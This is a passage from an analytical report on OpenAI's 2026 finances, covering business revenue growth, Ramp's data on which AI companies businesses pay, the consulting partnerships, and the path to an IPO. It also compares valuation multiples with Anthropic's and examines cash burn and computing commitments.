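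Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and the rest when OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI agreed to expand its existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years. Neither amount belongs in the $25 billion, because the first is an investment and the second is a cost to OpenAI. The Amazon deal can't have contributed to February's sales either, because the runtime wasn't due to launch for a few months.

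In an April memo to employees, Dresser explained the strategy and accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue. According to GeekWire, Dresser called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but complained that it had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Dresser wrote that for many of them, that was Amazon's Bedrock. A company that keeps its data on AWS has already negotiated prices with Amazon and checked Amazon's security. Buying a model there may only add a line to its monthly bill, while buying it from Microsoft could mean a new contract and months of review.

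In a memo reported in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser describes demand for the Amazon offering as "frankly staggering" and says OpenAI wanted to turn it into a "scaled distribution channel". The memo was meant to encourage OpenAI's staff, and Dresser measured demand by customer inquiries, not signed contracts or sales. Still, the memo's complaint about Microsoft was evidently serious, because the two companies revised their agreement about two weeks later.

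The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made much the same complaint in November, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Friar said the Azure contract had held OpenAI back and that Anthropic's success had shown her the value of selling through other clouds. She expected such sales to drive strong growth in 2027, which suggests that they were not yet doing so in 2026. OpenAI leaves its Amazon sales out of its annualized revenue, so even fast growth there may not appear in the next leaked figure.

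### Business sales after March

Business revenue caught up with consumer revenue sooner than OpenAI had forecast. In November, Friar said that business revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third and now made up half of the total, while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) also reports the doubling and the even split.

These claims can be checked against total revenue, which rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. If b is business revenue in the second quarter, then:

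2b + 1.2 × (6.7 − b) = 10

This gives b = 2.45, so the two groups' revenue would have been as follows.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $2.45 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.45 billion |
| Consumers | $4.25 billion | $5.1 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $3.3 billion |

The third-quarter split is 49% to 51%, close to the half and half that Friar described, so the claims are largely consistent. The one discrepancy is that businesses would have provided only 37% of second-quarter revenue, although OpenAI said in March that their share was "more than 40%". If their second-quarter share was 40%, business revenue grew by 93%, which an executive could reasonably call doubling. In both cases, businesses supplied about three quarters of OpenAI's growth in the third quarter.

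Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products and Dots, which 杨 describes as OpenAI's agent platform for businesses. The Information reported stronger demand for newer models and business products. The Bloomberg article in The Straits Times also cites "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. None of these explanations mentions the consulting firms. Consultants may have helped install some of the agents, particularly if Dots is built on Frontier or has replaced it, but nobody has reported either.

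These explanations also weaken OpenAI's February diagnosis that its models were already good enough and companies only lacked the organization to use them. Business sales rose sharply when OpenAI improved the models and cut prices, which suggests that quality and cost had been holding back at least some customers.

Friar also said that sales of products for small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. Few companies of that size hire McKinsey or Accenture. Without dollar amounts, it is impossible to tell how much of the $2.45 billion increase came from these smaller companies.

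### Which AI companies businesses pay

The best independent evidence comes from Ramp, which can see what its customers pay by card or invoice. Its monthly index gives the percentage of those businesses that paid each AI company. The January figures are from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), the April figures from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and the October figures from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

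| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI lost customers in the two months after it announced the consulting partnerships, then gained more than it had lost. Neither change shows how effective the consultants were, because a project that began in March is unlikely to have been in daily use by April. Over the whole period, OpenAI gained 4.7 percentage points and Anthropic gained 25.3.

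The Decoder notes that the index counts the companies that pay for AI, not how much they spend, so a business with one $25 seat counts the same as one that spends $25 million. It also notes that Ramp's customers are mostly American. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. That figure comes from Ramp's data, so it describes only Ramp's customers and doesn't independently support the index.

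From July to September, the share of businesses in Ramp's index paying OpenAI rose by only about one point, from 39.7% to around 40.6%, while OpenAI's business revenue roughly doubled. If Ramp's customers are at all typical, nearly all of that growth came from existing customers spending more. Consultants could have contributed by helping those customers find new uses for AI, but they can't have brought in many new customers.

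Spending is also concentrated. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and that most of this 1% are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. In October, the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI. The median business spent $16.32, less than the price of one ChatGPT Business seat. Growth outside the top group was slow, although the consulting partnerships were meant to spread AI to ordinary companies.

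Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Programmers can start using a coding agent in an afternoon, without a consultant to redesign their jobs. Customer service is more encouraging for the consultants, since its share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. OpenAI built Frontier for work like handling customer complaints, and the timing fits projects that began in the spring. But Kharazian doesn't identify the suppliers or say who installed the tools, and he thinks many of the tools may be ordinary chatbots running on cheaper models.

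Ramp has also looked for signs of unsupervised agents by checking whether businesses' AI usage continues at weekends, as it would if such agents made up much of it. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly token usage fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. If usage were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. The test can't rule out unsupervised agents altogether, because an agent that processes invoices, for example, might be idle on Sunday when no invoices arrive. But it makes it unlikely that unsupervised agents accounted for much of the summer's growth.

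Ramp's data has an important limitation for judging the partnerships, because its sample of mostly American businesses that use Ramp may include few of the consulting firms' clients. Those clients are mainly very large companies, many of them outside the United States. A successful Frontier project at a European bank, for example, would not appear in the data.

### Whether the consultants caused any of the growth

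The customer results that OpenAI published with Frontier can't be credited to the partnerships, because they appeared 18 days before OpenAI announced them. OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first customers, and BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile among those that had run pilots. But it gave no measured results for any of them. The numbers all belong to companies it did not name:

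- A manufacturer cut a production planning task from six weeks to one day.
- An investment company gave its salespeople over 90% more time with customers.
- An energy producer raised output by up to 5%, worth more than $1 billion in revenue.
- A company that tests hardware cut the time needed to find the cause of a failure from about four hours to a few minutes.

These results are hard to evaluate. "Over 90% more time" could mean going from two hours a week to four or from 15 to 29, and OpenAI doesn't say whether sales rose. In the hardware example, OpenAI writes that millions of tests failed and that engineers spent thousands of hours a year investigating them, but at four hours each, a million failures would take four million hours. The engineers must have investigated only a tiny fraction, or found that many failures had the same cause. The saving per investigation may be real, but multiplying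 it by the number of failed tests would overstate the total.

Anthropic had deals with the same four consulting firms before OpenAI announced its own partnerships, and the percentage of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% in December to 34.4% in April. Consultants may have contributed to that growth, but their effect is unclear because Anthropic was also benefiting from Claude Code and from sales through three clouds. OpenAI gained no obvious advantage by signing up firms that were already working with its main competitor.

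OpenAI's business revenue rose by $2.45 billion between the second and third quarters, or nearly $10 billion on an annual basis. To supply a quarter of that increase, consulting projects would have had to bring in about $2.5 billion a year. Even if each project brought OpenAI $1 million a year, about 12 times as much as the retailer's agent, the four firms would have needed to put roughly 2,500 projects into daily use within seven months, or more than 600 per firm. The product was open to only a few customers when they started.

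The consultants therefore probably supplied only a small part of OpenAI's growth in 2026, though their share could rise as longer projects finish. Their contribution would be much easier to judge if OpenAI published how many Frontier projects the four firms have started, how many are in daily use, and how much those customers spend. But some of those customers would have bought from OpenAI without a consultant, so the fairest test would compare them with similar companies that installed Frontier on their own.

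## OpenAI's preparation for an IPO

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 in June 2026 and now plans to go public in the first half of 2027. Anthropic submitted its own draft a week earlier, and its shares were trading publicly by November, which gives a rough idea of how long the process takes.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company that can sell ordinary shares | October 2025 | Already in place |
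| Audited accounts | Done for 2025 | Done for 2025 |
| Confidential draft S-1 | Announced 8 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Comments from the regulator | Not public | Between June and October 2026 |
| Public S-1 | Not yet | 26 October 2026 |
| Pricing and first day of trading | Planned for the first half of 2027 | November 2026 |

### The steps to a listing

OpenAI first had to change its structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 its investors held stakes in a subsidiary that capped their returns. Such stakes would have been awkward to trade on an exchange. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, which has ordinary shares. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control and about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. OpenAI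 Group PBC is the company that filed for the IPO in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026).

The second requirement is audited accounts. OpenAI has them for 2025, but a company that lists after about mid-February must also include audited accounts for the year that just ended. OpenAI's S-1 will therefore probably cover all of 2026, including the quarter on which the $25 billion figure is based.

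The company then confidentially sends a draft to the SEC, the stock market regulator. The SEC's staff send back questions, and the company revises the draft until they have no more. The public can't see the draft or the questions at this stage, so outsiders don't know how far OpenAI's review has progressed.

OpenAI has to wait 15 days after making its S-1 public before it can start its roadshow, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic took 147 days to go from its draft to a public S-1, which at first left the price and number of shares blank because companies usually settle these after hearing from investors. Its shares began trading 24 days later, on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). If OpenAI also needs 24 days, it will have to publish its S-1 by about 6 June 2027 to list in the first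 half of the year.

### How the listing moved to 2027

In early April 2026, The Information reported that Sam Altman was then hoping to take OpenAI public as soon as the fourth quarter, while Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had suggested internally that the company might not be ready, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*. Friar cited the remaining procedural and organizational work and the risks from OpenAI's spending commitments, according to the passage that Zitron quotes. Notebookcheck notes that Reuters could not verify the report and that OpenAI did not immediately respond.

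Later that month Altman and Friar jointly dismissed a report that they disagreed about computing costs. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes argues in *OpenAI* (2026) that when two executives feel compelled to call such a report "ridiculous", it is usually close to accurate. That seems unfair, because silence would hardly have looked better.

Friar told Bloomberg on 30 April that OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level" but declined to claim that it had "hit on absolutely everything" (*OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products*, 2026). Her statements are compatible with the reports of missed monthly targets.

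The Information reported on 20 May that OpenAI would file for an IPO within weeks. A day later, it reported that Altman had told staff the listing might have to wait. OpenAI confirmed the filing on 8 June. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company said it was announcing the draft because it expected the news to leak. It also said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

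Three explanations for the delay followed over the summer:

- On 25 June, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027 because technology stocks had been volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026).
- Four days later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, described Altman as holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.
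- On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and ruled out 2026.

Altman spoke just after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly. His explanation is the only one of these on the record, and also the most flattering to OpenAI. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepts that the fears are valid but wonders whether they are easier to talk about than the company's present concerns. Safety may have decided the delay in September, but it can't have started the discussion, because OpenAI was already considering a delay in June.

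By 1 December, OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Friar's reported view that 2026 was too soon turned out to be right, whatever the reason for the delay. Rolfes had guessed that the listing would come in mid- to late 2027.

### The $122 billion round

OpenAI closed its last completed funding round on 31 March 2026, four weeks after the $25 billion story. It announced $122 billion in "committed capital", which is not the same as cash received, at a valuation of $852 billion. The total includes $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. But Amazon will provide $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without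 that $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion.

Amazon and Nvidia are also two of OpenAI's largest suppliers, so some of the money they invest will come back to them as payment for computing. The investment is still real, but a supplier that gains sales from its customer's growth may pay a higher share price than an ordinary investor would.

OpenAI raised more than $3 billion of the total through banks from individual investors, who bought in without an S-1. It also announced that several ARK Invest exchange-traded funds would hold its shares.

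Reuters reported in March that an IPO could value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion, 17% more than the valuation at which investors bought shares that month. By September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the request to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the round was still open in early December and that OpenAI had given investors more time. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly. Anyone who had bought at $1.25 trillion would then have a loss at the IPO, which is a good reason for investors to hesitate now.

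### What an S-1 does to annualized revenue

OpenAI's S-1 will include audited accounts showing recognized revenue for each of the past three years, which readers can compare with any annualized figure. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue if the S-1 contains a material misstatement.

A company may still include annualized revenue. The SEC issued guidance on such performance metrics in January 2020, and it generally expects a company that uses one to provide:

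- a clear definition of the metric and how the company calculates it;
- the reasons it is useful to investors;
- how managers use it to run the business.

If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the figures. It may also need to recalculate earlier figures so that readers can compare them.

OpenAI would have had to name the four weeks it used for the $25 billion, state whether it multiplied by 12 or 13, and explain whether the total included payments from Microsoft. These are the main details outsiders have had to guess. OpenAI apparently twice changed how it treated those payments between June 2025 and September 2026. It would have had to explain each change in a note, along with any switch to gross reporting like the one that turned $50 billion into $70 billion.

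Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* suggests that an audited filing settles which definition of run rate a company uses. A filing may do so, but because of the guidance rather than the audit, since auditors check the yearly accounts and not a metric based on four weeks of sales. The guidance also doesn't prescribe a formula, so OpenAI and Anthropic could define annualized revenue differently. Even if both disclosed their definitions in full, readers would need to do some work to compare the figures.

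### What investors learned from Anthropic's filing

Before October 2026, investors outside Anthropic had a good idea of how fast it was selling but knew much less about its costs, its debts and who would control it. Tully found three very different results in the filing for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion.

| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Net result under GAAP | Loss of $80 billion |
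| Adjusted operating income | Profit of $1.62 billion |
| Free cash flow | $3.45 billion coming in |

Most of the $80 billion loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed to the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The adjusted figure excludes this charge and others, including the shares Anthropic gives its employees. Free cash flow is the cash from running the business minus spending on equipment. Anthropic was hugely unprofitable or comfortably profitable depending on the measure used, and annualized revenue does not reflect that difference.

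The filing also showed that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing capacity, or about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar spent on that capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, it had earned less than 70 cents per dollar. That improvement is probably the most useful information in the filing for valuing the company, and nobody could have calculated it from a run rate.

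Tully counts $630 billion of computing agreements for Anthropic, $441 billion (70%) of which it can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably by including some that Tully leaves out. In April, Rolfes had said Anthropic had about a twelfth of OpenAI's infrastructure obligations, which would have been around $96 billion. Anthropic may have signed most of its contracts after April, but by the time it listed, the contrast Rolfes drew had largely disappeared.

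Investors also learned that they would have little say in how Anthropic is run. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board. OpenAI will have to be just as clear in its S-1 about the powers of its nonprofit.

In October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic eventually sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raising more than $100 billion. The filing may have made buyers more cautious, though market sentiment could have had the same effect.

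### What the valuations imply

Investors often compare young companies by dividing their valuation by their annualized revenue. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation was about 34 times the leaked $25 billion. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February was about 27 times the $14 billion it announced that month. By this measure, investors were paying about a quarter more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI, even though Anthropic was growing several times faster.

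Part of that premium comes from the accounting, because Anthropic's $14 billion was gross and OpenAI's $25 billion was net, at least for sales through Microsoft. The table uses the same adjustments as before, with 47% of Anthropic's sales going through partners, who keep 16% of those sales.

| Basis | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 34.1 | 27.1 |
| Both net | 34.1 | 29.3 |
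| Both gross, with $10 billion a year of Azure sales | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| Both gross, with $1.5 billion a year of Azure sales | 32.5 | 27.1 |

The $10 billion is the highest figure consistent with Semafor's report, and the $1.5 billion is implied by Microsoft's payments in 2025. OpenAI was the cheaper company on a gross basis only if customers were spending more than about $8 billion a year on its models through Azure. That seems unlikely, so OpenAI was probably 16% to 20% more expensive.

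The ratio of valuation to revenue also depends on which figures are used. The $852 billion valuation is "post-money", so it includes the $122 billion that investors had just promised. Without that money, they valued the business at $730 billion, or 29 times the $25 billion in annualized revenue. The $852 billion is 65 times the $13.07 billion of revenue that OpenAI recognized in 2025. All of these ratios are correct, but someone selling the shares will prefer to cite the lowest.

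The accounting had a more practical effect in the autumn. A valuation of $1.4 trillion was about 20 times OpenAI's annualized revenue if that revenue was almost $70 billion, but 28 times the corrected figure of almost $50 billion. An investor unwilling to pay more than 20 times revenue would have valued the company at no more than about $1 trillion. The correction probably made it harder to raise the round, though nobody has reported it as the reason the round struggled.

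Anthropic's share price now gives investors a public benchmark, but reports of that price conflict. Dina, citing the Financial Times, put Anthropic's value at $1.4 trillion on 2 December, below its IPO valuation. Two days later, Forlini reported that the shares were 45% above their IPO price, which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion. The shares would have had to rise by more than half in a few days for both reports to be true, so one is probably wrong or out of date.

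Which one is right matters a great deal to OpenAI. The table reduces Anthropic's $81 billion of annualized revenue to about $75 billion to exclude the cloud partners' share, then applies the resulting multiple to OpenAI's $50 billion.

| Anthropic's value | Multiple of net annualized revenue | OpenAI's value at the same multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (Dina) | 18.7 | $0.94 trillion |
| $1.5 trillion (IPO price) | 20.1 | $1 trillion |
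| About $2.2 trillion (Forlini) | 29.1 | $1.45 trillion |

OpenAI's target of $1.25 trillion looks expensive on the table's first two rows and cheap on the third. But applying the same multiple to OpenAI and Anthropic is generous to OpenAI, because the two companies lose very different amounts of money. One investor in both told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would be 17% below Anthropic's IPO valuation.

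### Losses and cash

Reports of OpenAI's losses differ mainly because they measure different things. An operating loss is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, and those costs normally include shares given to employees. An adjusted operating loss usually excludes those shares because they use no cash. Cash burn is how much the company's cash falls, before counting new money from investors.

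| Measure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spending minus revenue | 2025 | About $21 billion |
| Cash burn | 2025 | $8 billion |
| Cash burn | First quarter of 2026 | $3.7 billion |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | Third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | Third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion |
| Cash burn, forecast | 2026 | $45 billion |
| Cash burn, forecast | 2027 | $40 billion |

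The adjusted loss comes from an earlier article by Dina in The Next Web on OpenAI's third quarter. The 2025 spending comes from the audited accounts. The cash burn figures for 2025 and the first quarter come from *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information.

Including stock pay, OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost more in those three months than Anthropic had lost from operations since its founding, according to the Financial Times.

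In February OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash during 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the forecast has since risen by roughly 80%, to $45 billion, with the burn expected to accelerate in the second half of the year. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the other three would have to average almost $14 billion. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to computing contracts and to hardware, including a custom chip and a consumer device. Revenue exceeded the plan over the same period, so weak sales are not the cause. OpenAI now expects revenue of $35 billion for the year, about 16% above its earlier forecast.

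OpenAI is not about to run out of money. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 杨, and a source told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it used $20 billion in the fourth quarter, a high figure even at the present rate, and $40 billion in 2027, it would still have between $40 billion and $70 billion at the end of 2027 without raising more money.

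In a July presentation, OpenAI put its total negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, Dina reports. Subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. On those numbers, OpenAI would need to find another $120 billion to $150 billion by 2030, more than Anthropic raised in the largest IPO on record. Amazon's conditional $35 billion would cover about a quarter of that.

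### The computing plans

Reports give three different totals for OpenAI's computing plans. Reuters reported in March that the company aimed to spend roughly $600 billion through 2030. 杨 reports that earlier in the year OpenAI expected its computing agreements to cost about $750 billion over the same period. In April, Rolfes counted $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations.

The last total is higher partly because it counts the full announced value of each contract, and some contracts may run past 2030. The amounts Rolfes lists for each supplier, led by $350 billion for Broadcom, $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft, add up to $1.25 trillion, which is $100 billion more than the headline total. The difference matches the expansion of the Amazon contract, which the headline total seems to leave out.

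Even the lowest spending plan, $600 billion over five years, averages $120 billion a year, while OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026. Rolfes's main worry is that the obligations are fixed while revenue is not. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, and in April Rolfes expected OpenAI to earn less than that in 2027.

OpenAI has since told investors to expect about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times this year's. Oracle would then take 57 cents of each dollar. Whether the forecast is realistic depends on the growth it requires. If OpenAI starts from $50 billion of annualized revenue in December 2026 and grows by the same percentage every month, then its 2027 revenue in billions of dollars is:

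(50 ÷ 12) × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)¹²]

To reach $105 billion in revenue in 2027, OpenAI would have to grow by 11% a month for twelve months and finish the year with annualized revenue of about $175 billion. At 8% a month, its average between February and November 2026, revenue for the year would be about $85 billion. Growth was close to zero in the last two of those months.

OpenAI's computing commitments are so large that reserving too much looks like a greater danger than reserving too little. Signing large contracts early still has some merit, because a company that reserves too little pays more for each unit of computing or turns customers away. OpenAI's margins were lower in 2025 because it had to buy more expensive computing at the last minute, according to the report that Zitron summarizes, and Anthropic paid a similar premium in the third quarter of 2026.

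### Listing soon or waiting

Friar made the case for listing to the Associated Press in June, in a story carried by Fortune (2026). Public markets are much bigger than private ones, she said, and a listing is a "credentializing moment" because outsiders check the company's balance sheet and the SEC supervises it. The size of the market is the stronger argument. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March. By the end of the year it had far more annualized revenue but was struggling to raise $20 billion. Private investors may have reached the limit of how much they want to hold in one company.

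OpenAI also plans to borrow money. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its loans expensive, according to the Financial Times. It could get a rating without going public, but several years of published accounts would make lenders more comfortable. A listing would also be one way to release Amazon's $35 billion, which is worth more to OpenAI than the whole round it is trying to close.

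Rolfes also argued that the first large AI company to list sets the valuation multiple by which investors judge the rest, and that OpenAI risked listing after a rival with better finances. Anthropic has now listed, so OpenAI can no longer avoid the comparison by listing quickly. If Anthropic's shares are really 45% above their offer price, listing second may even have helped OpenAI.

The arguments for waiting are stronger for the next few months. OpenAI has enough cash for 2027, and it would be selling shares at a bad moment, because its revenue has been flat since September and its last reported quarter had a $13.5 billion operating loss. Rolfes thought in April that investors would want several more quarters of good results before trusting OpenAI to turn its commitments into cash, and the autumn has given them more reasons to wait. A public company also has to report every quarter, and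 Friar described OpenAI in the spring as a young business that is "not perfectly forecastable". Missed monthly targets, which now leak to one newspaper, would affect the share price.

Delaying the IPO helps OpenAI only if growth returns. At the rate forecast for 2027, OpenAI would use about $10 billion of cash for each quarter it waits, and the large Oracle payments begin that year. A listing in the first half of 2027 would give investors the audited results for 2026 and perhaps one more quarter, so OpenAI has until about March 2027 to show that the plateau was temporary. If it can't, it could postpone again and fund itself from its cash for the rest of the year, but it would then be negotiating with investors who know roughly when that money will run out.
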